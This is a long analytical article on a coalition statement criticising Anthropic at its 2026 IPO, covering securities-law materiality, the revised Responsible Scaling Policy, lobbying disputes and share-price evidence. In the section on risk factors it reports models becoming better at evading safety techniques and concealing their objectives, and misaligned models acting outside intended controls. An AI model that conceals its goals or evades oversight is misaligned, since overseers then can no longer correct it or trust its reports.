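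Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei on October 27, the day after the prospectus became public. 杨 reported in DoNews that Warren asked whether Anthropic's safety controls were keeping up with its models and how raising money on the stock market would affect the risks. She also asked about the company's spending commitments that it cannot cancel, and how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it. Warren wanted answers by November 3, a week before the roadshow opened. Although Levine and Warren were writing to the company, an investor could have raised nearly all of their points with Anthropic's executives before placing an order, which would have been much harder to do with the coalition's three sentences.

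### Why only Anthropic

Critics of the statement can fairly ask why the coalition criticised one company by name when several are racing to build self-improving AI. Soares said that AI companies' leaders usually defend themselves by arguing that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. If that is true of Anthropic, a campaign against it could help less careful competitors.

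In the introduction to *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the organisers accept that "Anthropic and its rivals" are all racing. They argue that Anthropic differs because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation to advance its commercial and political ambitions.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and signed the statement, makes the argument more forcefully. In *Anthropic delenda est*, Elmore calls Anthropic perhaps "the most insidious AI company", even if others are more evil. Elmore thinks Anthropic does the same harm as its competitors, and further harm by popularising the premature idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it.

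The word "uniquely" is too strong, because OpenAI has also long made promises about safety, and Ilya Sutskever, one of its co-founders, named the company he started in 2024 Safe Superintelligence. Still, Anthropic relies on its reputation for safety more than any other large AI developer, so it was reasonable for the organisers to direct the complaint about branding at Anthropic.

Their answer gives less support to the verdict that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". If racing to build self-improving AI makes a company unsafe, then all the competitors are unsafe too, and the statement gives no way to compare them. An investor persuaded by it could sell Anthropic shares and put the money into a rival with weaker safeguards.

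The state officials avoided this difficulty by asking for a general standard. Laura Montoya, New Mexico's treasurer, called their demands a bare minimum and said they applied beyond Anthropic, according to 东方财富网. She wants every AI company to show a clear commitment to transparency, safety and responsible governance before it sells shares to the public.

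## Whether the statement told investors anything new

Investors could already find almost every fact in the MisAnthropic Statement in Anthropic's prospectus or in the press, but the list of signatories was new. A warning can move a share price only by changing what investors believe, and the price they are willing to pay usually reflects what they already know.

### The legal test

US securities law treats information as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court set the standard in 1976 in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a case about a shareholder vote, and extended it to share trading in 1988 in *Basic v. Levinson*. An omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely have thought it "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". The total mix includes the prospectus, press coverage and the company's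 earlier announcements.

The Court told judges to weigh the probability of an event that may never happen against the size of its consequences. Even a small chance of a disaster can therefore be material, which is presumably why Anthropic's lawyers wrote so much about disasters in the filing.

The duty to disclose falls on the company selling the shares, not on the coalition, but the test is still a useful way to judge the coalition's statement. Self-improving AI is extremely important to Anthropic's value, but one more mention of it can still leave the total mix of information unchanged.

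### What Anthropic had told investors about the danger

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic covered competition and regulation, as most companies do, but also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It acknowledged that its models had got better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might make their alignment harder to measure. It added that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident.

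According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already circumvented them. The admission matters legally because in 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over filings that presented a risk as hypothetical after it had materialised. Anthropic also told investors that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.

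Several of the coalition's phrases have close counterparts in the filing.

| The MisAnthropic Statement | Anthropic's filing |
|---|---|
| Self-improving AI "could concentrate power" | AI has "the potential to concentrate power and wealth" |
| It could "escape human control" | Misaligned behaviour could lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls" |
| Anthropic "races to build it first" | Its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" |
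| Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" | Its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" |

The last pair matches least closely, because a company can admit that its safeguards are imperfect and still be safer than its competitors. On the other three points, an investor who had read the risk factors would have learned little from the statement.

Some readers thought that Anthropic had still understated the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, reviewed the document two days after its release and complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The key sentence does begin "Concerns have been raised", and it attributes those concerns to unnamed people inside and outside the company. One of the people inside is the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance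 that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reminded readers on the day the filing came out. The figure was therefore part of the total mix of information available to investors, even though that sentence omitted it.

In a commentary that Fortune published on October 30, Bhaskar Chakravorti argued that Anthropic's filing devoted 69,800 words to the risks AI poses to investors and said little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly because SEC rules require a company to disclose the factors that make its shares a risky investment, so it can comply fully while barely discussing harm to people who own no shares. The coalition's complaint was largely about that kind of harm, so its statement did cover something that Anthropic had treated thinly. But the statement added more moral argument than information about the shares.

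Human extinction would also kill the owners of other companies' shares, so the risk of it gives nobody a financial reason to avoid Anthropic's. But a smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack or disease outbreak traced to Claude, could ruin Anthropic's shareholders without causing the rest of the stock market to collapse, particularly if insurers would not pay.

The filing's length is a reason to think the statement told some investors something new. The filing has 69,800 words and the statement has 69. Reading the filing at an ordinary speed takes more than four and a half hours, and few small investors will have spent that long on it. The law assumes a reasonable investor who can draw on all public information, but someone who had put in a request through a broker's app may have first seen some of these warnings on November 18.

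### Warning about self-improving AI while building it

The Center for AI Safety alleged that Anthropic was presenting recursive self-improvement as an advantage, which any investor could check in the prospectus. Mowshowitz had checked three weeks before the statement. By his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it.

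On November 10, the day the roadshow opened, Anthropic amended the filing to add that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. A company can meet that threshold by observing the acceleration or by expecting it. Anthropic said it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This disclosure is probably the strongest single piece of evidence for the charge. Anthropic made it eight days before the coalition published anything, and the signatories' three-sentence statement did not mention it.

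The press had covered the subject since at least June, when Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*. Citing that publication, Fortune reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Later that month, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) described the company's position as impossible.

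In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to City AM. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on overseeing advanced models, gave a personal view that AI developers think their own products might wipe out humanity, and that commercial pressure is one reason they keep going. Coxon's accusation closely resembles the statement's first sentence.

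Financial journalists had noticed the risk weeks before the prospectus became public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* treated the end of civilisation as a problem for the lawyers drafting Anthropic's offering documents, and included an attempt at drafting the risk factor.

Anthropic answered in September that it had always been open about both the benefits and the risks, and that it wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable way" to pace the release of powerful models. "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, since rivals who agree to hold back products can end up in court.

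Amodei had called for an industry slowdown that month in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The prospectus shows how far Anthropic would go alone. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside examiners working within the company), but the rest has to apply across the industry. So an investor in October could already see that Amodei's call did not commit Anthropic to slowing down by itself.

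Whether this is hypocrisy depends on what would happen if Anthropic stopped. If its rivals would reach self-improving AI at about the same date anyway, Anthropic can consistently warn about the technology while building it. If its progress pushes the others to go faster, as many of the signatories think, the warnings are an admission that it is adding to the danger. The statement doesn't help settle this, and it is hard to judge from outside. The coalition also inferred the word "first". A company that says it will lose unless it develops a technology is clearly racing, but it might be satisfied with not coming last.

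### The weakened safety pledges

The coalition wrote that Anthropic "has quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin reported that the Center meant the February revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, it promised to stop scaling up its models if it could not first put the required safeguards in place, regardless of what anyone else did. Critics doubted the promise even then. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum page that was public by December 2025, summarised one argument that Anthropic had no clear procedure for deciding when to halt, and that fundraising and competition drove its decisions more than formal safety rules did.

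The third version, published on February 24, removed the promise. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It has also committed to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. It would still delay development, but under much narrower conditions. Its leaders would have to believe both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

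Explaining the decision to Time magazine, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that the science of testing models had proved too uncertain to give clear thresholds, and that governments had not moved as it had hoped. These reasons are serious, but a promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard, and Anthropic could have foreseen these problems in 2023, when it already had competitors and immature tests.

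"Weakened" is therefore accurate about the commitment to pause. Someone at Anthropic might object that the new reports and outside reviews strengthen the policy in other respects, and that a company is more likely to keep a realistic promise. But the coalition was complaining about pledges, and Anthropic had withdrawn the most important one.

Anthropic did not make the February revision "quietly". It published the new policy with an explanation, and Kaplan gave an interview about it to one of the best-known magazines in the world. Even a hostile critic, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business".

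The word better describes a change Anthropic made in May 2025, shortly before releasing a model that needed stronger protection, when it narrowed the kinds of insider theft its security had to withstand. Anthropic recorded the change in the policy's change log, where specialists found it, but most people never heard of it. If the coalition meant that sort of revision, it could have said so.

Investors had nine months to take in the February change, and anyone who missed it could have learned much the same from the prospectus, in which Anthropic made clear that it would not pace development alone. Anthropic's continued use of the policy might have misled them, however. In September it cited the Responsible Scaling Policy as part of its defence against Coxon. City AM's article told readers that the policy "sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards", but not that the firmest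 commitment to slow down had gone. This is the best example of what the coalition calls safety branding. A lawsuit based on it would still be weak, because courts tend to treat general claims about a company's responsibility as sales talk, and anyone could read the revised policy.

### Lobbying

The charge that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation" covers more history than the other two. The dispute began in California in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to remove the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made some of the changes, Anthropic wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. The Center for AI Safety had a direct interest in this dispute,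 because the bills it accuses Anthropic of weakening include SB 1047, which its own lobbying arm co-sponsored.

Amodei gives a different account. In a long post on December 7, 2026, he wrote that all the big AI companies loathed the bill and that he had expected a veto unless at least one of them was neutral or supportive. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments and called the governor, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). If he judged the politics correctly, the amendments were an attempt to save the bill. A sponsor who had wanted the stronger version could reasonably see the same letter as what weakened it. The governor vetoed the bill, so the result can't prove either view.

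Anthropic's record since then is mixed, but a good part of it shows that the company was not only trying to avoid rules. It supported SB 53, a narrower California law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had then pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had played a key role in passing what he called the strongest state law in the country, in Illinois. It had also paid for opposition to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against AI regulation.

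The most damaging evidence emerged a month before the statement, on October 16, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

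According to the outline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have had independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each leading developer and its models. Developers could have paid the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would have had 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the department. The bill would also have overridden some state laws on AI, a step known as preemption.

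Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and arguably made it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. To Hashim, it looked as though Anthropic's business interests had won.

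Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the main objections in public:

- On state laws, Cimino said that Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override them only with a very strong federal standard. The draft left states in charge of matters such as child protection and whistleblowers, and the company would rewrite it to give them more.
- On blocking models, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court, with an independent evaluator's assessment behind it. Cimino thought such a large power needed protection against abuse, but agreed that the burden of proof should not be so high that nobody ever used it.
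- On the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds, Anthropic had copied them from California law, and Cimino accepted that it was probably time to look at them again.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted Cimino's answers and rejected most of them. Cimino had compared the court procedure to urgent action over workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with advanced AI may be impossible to undo, so the government must be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. He pointed out that a court can already halt work at an imminently dangerous workplace without first notifying the employer. He also worried that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information about what was happening inside the company.

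According to Cimino, the draft contained nothing from Amodei's essay on pacing because those ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn them into legislation. This may well be true, since the essay was only a month old. Still, Amodei was publicly asking the industry to slow down at about the time his staff were showing Congress a bill that would not have slowed it.

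Amodei later conceded some of this, writing on December 7 that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that the wording on state laws was too broad, and that his team should not have made it look like a finished bill. He took responsibility for the mistakes but said that he had never read the draft and that it went beyond what the team was supposed to produce, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). His account is hard to reconcile with that of a company spokesperson, who in October, before most of the criticism, had described the draft's contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

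"Self-serving" is the hardest word in the statement to test, because people use it to accuse Anthropic of opposite things. Hashim and the Center mean that the company wants rules too weak to constrain it. Critics of Amodei's December post mostly meant that he wants strict rules to crush openly available models that compete with Claude. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US could both sign the sentence without agreeing on which accusation is true. An investor would need to know, since weak rules would cut Anthropic's costs and strict ones might remove some of its competitors, though either could be good for the shares.

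Anthropic had also warned investors in its risk factors that its politics might cost it money, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company said that its advocacy had drawn criticism "from influential political figures" and could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. It had supported political groups and expected to continue. But in the passages Stanciuc reported, the danger comes from officials who dislike Anthropic's stance on safety, whereas the coalition said that the company did not take safety seriously enough. An investor who relied on those passages might have been surprised to see Anthropic lose support on both sides, although the quarrel over the leaked bill had made this fairly plain by October 20.

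### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly in the three weeks after the coalition published it. The publicity limits probably do not fully explain this, since the company had defended the Responsible Scaling Policy in public before. It may have decided that arguing with more than 1,000 signatories would draw more attention to them.

Apart from Amodei's remarks at the opening bell, the closest thing to a reply is his December 7 post, which answered Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, rather than the coalition. Bullock had complained that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety legislation but that people should now judge them by their actions. The coalition's complaint is similar, so Amodei would probably answer the lobbying charge in the same way. The post came too late to help anyone deciding whether to buy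 shares in the IPO.

### Old facts and new signatures

A court would probably find that the statement added nothing to the total mix of information available to investors. In 2010 David Einhorn, a well-known hedge fund manager, argued in a presentation that a Florida property company called St. Joe had greatly overvalued its land. The shares fell by about a fifth in two days. Shareholders sued, and in 2013 a federal appeals court decided in *Meyer v. Greene* that Einhorn had revealed nothing new, because his presentation relied entirely on public information. The MisAnthropic Statement offered less than Einhorn's presentation, which had at least analysed the company's accounts.

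The same case shows why old facts can still affect a price. Investors could already get the information about St. Joe before Einhorn spoke, but many of them evidently had not thought it through, or trusted his judgement more than their own. They also knew he was betting his fund's money against the company and had a record of being right about such things. If investors gave the coalition's view similar weight, the signatures would be new information to them even if the facts in the statement were not.

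Investors learn most from a signature when the signer knows more than the public does or was not expected to sign. Many signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* meet neither condition. Elmore had accused Anthropic of "safety washing" by June, and Nate Soares has opposed building superintelligence for years, so their signatures were unlikely to change anyone's estimate of the company. Peter Scholze, James Maynard and Oliver Hart were more surprising because they have no obvious quarrel with the company, but they also have no obvious inside knowledge of it.

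Geoffrey Irving may be the most informative signatory. He was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading companies' models, and has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so an investor might reasonably wonder what he has seen. But the statement he signed contains no private information, and nobody on the website's list mentions having worked at Anthropic. Coxon had worked there, and Evan Hubinger still did when he backed Coxon's comments. Anyone who wanted to learn from people close to the models learned more from those two in September than from the whole coalition in November.

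The range of people who signed was new, however. Until then an investor could dismiss attacks on Anthropic as coming from campaigners who want to halt AI, or from rivals and free-market politicians who think the company exaggerates the dangers. Mathematicians, constitutional lawyers, open-source developers and safety researchers had not previously signed the same statement about the company. Their doing so was evidence about Anthropic's reputation, which helps it recruit researchers, sell to cautious businesses and be heard in Congress. Losing part of that reputation could cost a good deal of money, but slowly, as potential hires go elsewhere and laws turn out differently, and nobody could have estimated the amount on the evening of November 18.

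## Measuring the market's response

Nobody can tell from Anthropic's share price whether the MisAnthropic Statement put investors off. The standard method needs prices from before the news, and the shares had never traded when the coalition published it. Several other figures can stand in for the missing prices, but all are too crude to detect an effect worth tens of billions of dollars.

### The event study

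Economists measure how news affects a share price with an event study. They compare the share's actual return on the day of the news with the return they would have expected given what the rest of the market did. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's typical return on a day when the market does not move, and β is how strongly the share tends to move with the market. Researchers estimate both by fitting a line to the share's daily returns over a period that ends before the news, often 120 to 250 trading days.

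Suppose a company has an α of zero and a β of 1.5, and its shares fall 5% on the day a campaigner attacks it, while the market falls 2%. The expected return is −3%, so the abnormal return is −2%. The researcher checks how often the share has an abnormal return that large on days without news. If it happens every week, the attack may not have affected the share price.

The market's return was the only term in the formula available on November 18. Anthropic had no trading history from which to estimate α and β, and it had no actual return, because calculating a return takes two prices and its first market price came a day later.

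Later trading can't supply a reliable β. Fitting the line to five of the sessions between November 20 and 30 gives a β of about 0.9, but leaving out November 23 raises it to about 3. On that day the Nasdaq index rose 6.5%, according to the German article *Anthropic-Aktie trotz KI-Rally im Minus* (2026), while Anthropic fell 1.4%. If the market drops 2%, the first β predicts a fall of about 1.8% in Anthropic's stock and the second a fall of about 6%, a difference of roughly $60 billion in market value. These sessions also came after the statement, so they would already include any lasting effect it had.

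Subtracting the market's return creates its own problem when the company is this large. In *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, Bomey (2026) reported for Axios that Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at Nationwide, thought Anthropic's slide was "dragging the broader AI ecosystem lower". If Hackett was right, subtracting the market's fall also subtracts part of the effect of Anthropic's own bad news.

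Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic, and their shares traded throughout November 18, but any effect on their prices would be far too small to detect. A company worth $3 trillion that owned a tenth of Anthropic would lose about $1.5 billion, or 0.05% of its own value, if Anthropic lost 1% of its value. Shares in large companies often move more than that within minutes.

### The offer price

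The earliest price after the statement is the offer price of $83, which news outlets reported about seven hours after the Center for AI Safety's post. It was 12% above the $74 midpoint of the price range. If $74 had still been the best guess at the offer price on Wednesday morning, the rise would suggest that the statement did little harm.

But that guess was eight days old by then. The banks had been guiding investors to $78 or more since Tuesday morning, and most orders had probably arrived by that afternoon. The $83 offer price was 6% above $78. Anthropic had also considered a price "well above $80". If that meant $85, the final price was 2% lower, a difference of about $36 billion in the company's valuation. So $83 can look like a gain or a loss, depending on the earlier price used for comparison.

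Banks also tend to raise an offer price by less than demand would justify, so the price is a poor record of how investors' opinions changed over a few hours. In a 1993 study, the economist Kathleen Weiss Hanley found that US shares rose by about 20% on their first day when the offer price was above the range and about 10% when it was within the range. One common explanation is that the banks reward large investors for revealing how much they want the shares.

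Katz (2026), in *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*, treated the price as a sign that investors had shrugged off their worries, which were about whether the industry's enormous spending would pay off, not about safety.

### The first day of trading

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The first-day return was therefore:

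($97.17 − $83) ÷ $83 = 17.1%

The gain was $14.17 a share, which put investors who had received the 980 million shares at the offer price ahead by $13.9 billion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, noted that the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows that day because of worries about AI. Krudy had reported before the market opened that Nasdaq 100 futures were up 1.92% overnight, so few people would have predicted the fall.

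A return of 17% is close to normal. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who has compiled data on US IPOs since 1980, puts the average first-day return at about 19%. The two-point difference can't be attributed to the statement, because returns vary far too much from one IPO to another. Michelle Lowry, Micah Officer and William Schwert studied US IPOs from 1965 to 2005 and measured returns over roughly the first month of trading. The average was 22%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 55 percentage points. Nearly a third of the returns were negative.

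SpaceX is a closer comparison for Anthropic than the average IPO, which is of a much smaller company. SpaceX listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and, according to ABC News, ended its first day at $2.1 trillion. If both valuations count the same shares, its first-day return was about 19%. Anthropic's return was nearly as high in a much worse market, as semiconductor shares had fallen by about a third since June.

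A higher first-day return might mean that investors were keener on Anthropic, but it might also mean that its banks were more cautious. The return is the gap between the offer price the banks set and the price investors then paid in the market. If the banks set a low offer price in a week when investors are nervous, the first-day return will be higher even if investors think no better of the company.

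*Anthropic Stock Came Within 5 Cents of Its $83 IPO Price* (Phillips, 2026) compares Anthropic's second day with those of three earlier technology listings. All percentages below are changes from the offer price.

| Company | Offer price | First close | Second close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 | $38 | +1% | −10% |
| Uber, 2019 | $45 | −8% | −18% |
| Arm, 2023 | $51 | +25% | +19% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $83 | +17% | +7% |

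Anthropic was within the range of the other three on both days. The first two days were also a poor guide to later performance. Facebook took more than a year to close above its offer price again, and has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world.

Investors who bought at the opening price of $111.50 had lost 13% by the close. They matter more for judging the statement than the investors who received shares at $83, because they had about 26 hours to read it before they bought. Whether or not they read it, they paid 34% more than the offer price. The shares rose as high as $115.10 before falling in the afternoon. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), a Reuters story, mentioned investors looking for quick gains, which anyone who had received shares at $83 could make by selling immediately.

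### Prices from before the listing

The best evidence would be a market price for Anthropic throughout the morning of November 18. Prediction markets can provide one, because their customers trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens, such as a company ending its first day above a certain value. If a contract like that traded at 50 cents at 10:00 am and 45 cents at 10:15, and AI shares had not moved in between, the statement would be the most obvious explanation for the drop.

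A price change would need careful interpretation, because one large customer can shift the price in a small market and traders that Wednesday were also watching for leaks about the offer price. Hourly prices would be much more useful than daily ones, because the change from Tuesday to Wednesday would combine the effects of the statement, any leaks and everything else that happened in between.

Nasdaq Private Market, which runs a marketplace for shares in unlisted companies, estimated in *Anthropic Stock* that Anthropic's share price was $88.55 on November 3, before the listing. The offer price of $83 was 6% lower than this estimate, and the first close was 10% higher. But the estimate was 15 days old when the coalition published, and technology shares had fallen in that time. IPO investors also expect a discount. The estimate is therefore useful mainly as a sign that $83 was a plausible price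 before anyone had heard of the statement.

### The next two weeks

Anthropic's shares closed below the offer price on their fourth day of trading and 46% above it on December 3. Some closing prices listed below are calculated from percentage changes in press reports. The market was closed on November 26 for Thanksgiving.

| Date | Close | Change | Nasdaq Composite | Causes that reporters gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
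| November 19 | $97.17 | +17.1% from the offer price | Fell | Strong demand for the shares |
| November 20 | $88.91 | −8.5% | −5.3% | Sell-off in AI shares, tighter credit, trouble at Nvidia |
| November 23 | $87.64 | −1.4% | +6.5% | Nvidia's recovery, Anthropic's governance, supply of shares |
| November 24 | $81.91 | −6.5% | Fell | High valuations, interest rates, or no clear cause |
| November 25 | $82.79 | +1.1% | −0.6% | Partial recovery, good news from AI suppliers |
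| November 27 | $91.88 | +11.0% | +2.3% | Rising market |
| November 30 | $106.45 | +15.9% | +1.5% | Recovery from the earlier fall |
| December 1 | A record, above $106.45 | Rose | | |
| December 2 | $111.81 | +5.0% over two days | | |
| December 3 | $121.04 | +8.3% | | Coming entry into the Nasdaq 100 |

On the morning of December 4, the shares reached $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 within minutes of the opening, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). The high was 68% above the previous week's low of $73.85, reported in AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

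Bomey attributed the November 20 fall to declining confidence in AI, tightening credit and a scandal at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned three days earlier. The company's shares fell 14% that Friday, after Reuters reported that the SEC was investigating its accounting. Phillips added that Broadcom, another chipmaker, had dropped 12% on a report that Google was cutting its plans for Broadcom's AI chips.

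Huang returned on Monday, November 23, and Nvidia's shares rose by about 30%, but Anthropic's fell slightly. *Anthropic-Aktie trotz KI-Rally im Minus* described Huang's comeback as a problem for Anthropic. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, suggested that the prospectus's details on governance and share supply were reasons for the weakness. Of these explanations, Moadel's comes closest to the coalition's concerns, although governance was more the subject of the state officials' letter.

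Reporters disagreed most about Tuesday, November 24, when the shares first fell below $83. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) described a wider technology sell-off, with worries about high valuations and rising interest rates. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) called the cause "not immediately clear". In Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026), an analyst said this was "the real price discovery", meaning that the market was only now finding out what the shares were worth. Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) reported that the shares had fallen as low as $75.61 before recovering to $81.91.

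The underwriters may have affected the timing. Their buying may have supported the price on Friday, when the shares fell to $83.05 before rising again. But that day they also exercised their option to buy 147 million extra shares from Anthropic. Underwriters usually sell these extra shares in advance, then either buy them back in the market or take them from the company. Because the underwriters took all of them from Anthropic, they had much less reason to buy in the market on Tuesday.

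The recovery began on Wednesday, when Anthropic gained 1% while most AI infrastructure shares fell (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). The two largest gains followed, 10.98% on November 27 and 15.86% on November 30, and both were far bigger than the market's rise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*; *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*).

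Index funds probably explain part of this. These funds hold every share in an index, so they must buy a company when it joins, regardless of its prospects. MSCI, which runs some of the most widely used indexes, was due to add Anthropic at the close on November 30. BNN Bloomberg cited an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that by the end of the year such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares offered. Thirty percent would be about $28 billion at the offer price. The German article *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq 100 could push the price even higher.

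Bomey, Phillips, Deutscher and Stan do not mention the MisAnthropic Statement, and neither do ABC News' account of the first day or BNN Bloomberg's of the fall below $83. Stan came closest, with one line each on protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and Senator Warren's letter. Tejal Patel of SOC Investment Group, which had urged caution before the sale, was discussing volatility when telling Reuters that the uncertainty about how far the shares might fall "should raise alarms for investors".

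The reporters' silence is only weak evidence that the statement had no effect. They have a few hours to explain a price movement and tend to choose the biggest news of the day. But they spend that time talking to traders and analysts, so if many people had been selling because of the statement, someone would probably have told them.

### How large an effect would have been visible

The six daily changes from November 20 to November 30 have a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points, which is enormous for a company of this size. Researchers usually call a one-day movement statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. That requires a movement of at least 1.96 standard deviations:

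1.96 × 9.7% = 19%

If the statement had changed Anthropic's value by less than about 19% in a day, an ordinary test would not have distinguished the change from the share's normal movements. At the IPO valuation of $1.49 trillion, 19% is about $280 billion. Subtracting the Nasdaq's return from Anthropic's lowers the threshold only to about 18%, or $260 billion.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if six days of trading were a reliable guide to the share's volatility, and because the test would detect an effect of exactly 19% only about half the time. An effect would need to be about 27%, or $400 billion, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

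An effect of 1% would be worth $15 billion, or about $11 billion counting only existing shares. Detecting it would require averaging the results of about 360 similar statements about similar companies. A longer trading history would help, but not enough. If Anthropic's shares had been listed for years and typically moved by 3% a day, the detection threshold would still be around 6%, or $88 billion.

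Attacks on companies sometimes have a visible effect on their share prices, as David Einhorn's presentation on St. Joe did. If the MisAnthropic Statement had likewise taken a fifth off Anthropic's price, the shares would have ended their first day at about $121 without it. They closed at that price on December 3. Index funds and a recovering market explain the rise much better than the possibility that the statement held the price down for two weeks until investors forgot about it. There is no evidence for that possibility, but the prices alone do not rule it out.

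### What research on media coverage would predict

Studies of the press suggest that the true effect was probably small. In 2007 the economist Paul Tetlock compared the tone of a daily *Wall Street Journal* column with the stock market's movements over 16 years. When the column was one standard deviation more pessimistic than usual, the Dow Jones index did about 0.08% worse the next day, and it mostly recovered within a week. For Anthropic, 0.08% would be about $1.2 billion, less than 1/200 of the smallest effect that anyone could have detected. A company's share price may well react more strongly to criticism of the company than an index does to a gloomy column, but it would have to react far more strongly for the effect to be detectable.

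Emanuele Bajo and Carlo Raimondo studied about 2,800 American IPOs and found in 2017 that shares rose more on the first day when newspaper coverage of the company had been more positive in tone. This implies that criticism should lower the first-day return. But Laura Xiaolei Liu, Ann Sherman and Yong Zhang found in 2014 that companies with more coverage before their IPOs were worth more in the long run. They argued that people can only buy shares they have noticed, which would make even hostile publicity slightly useful to a company.

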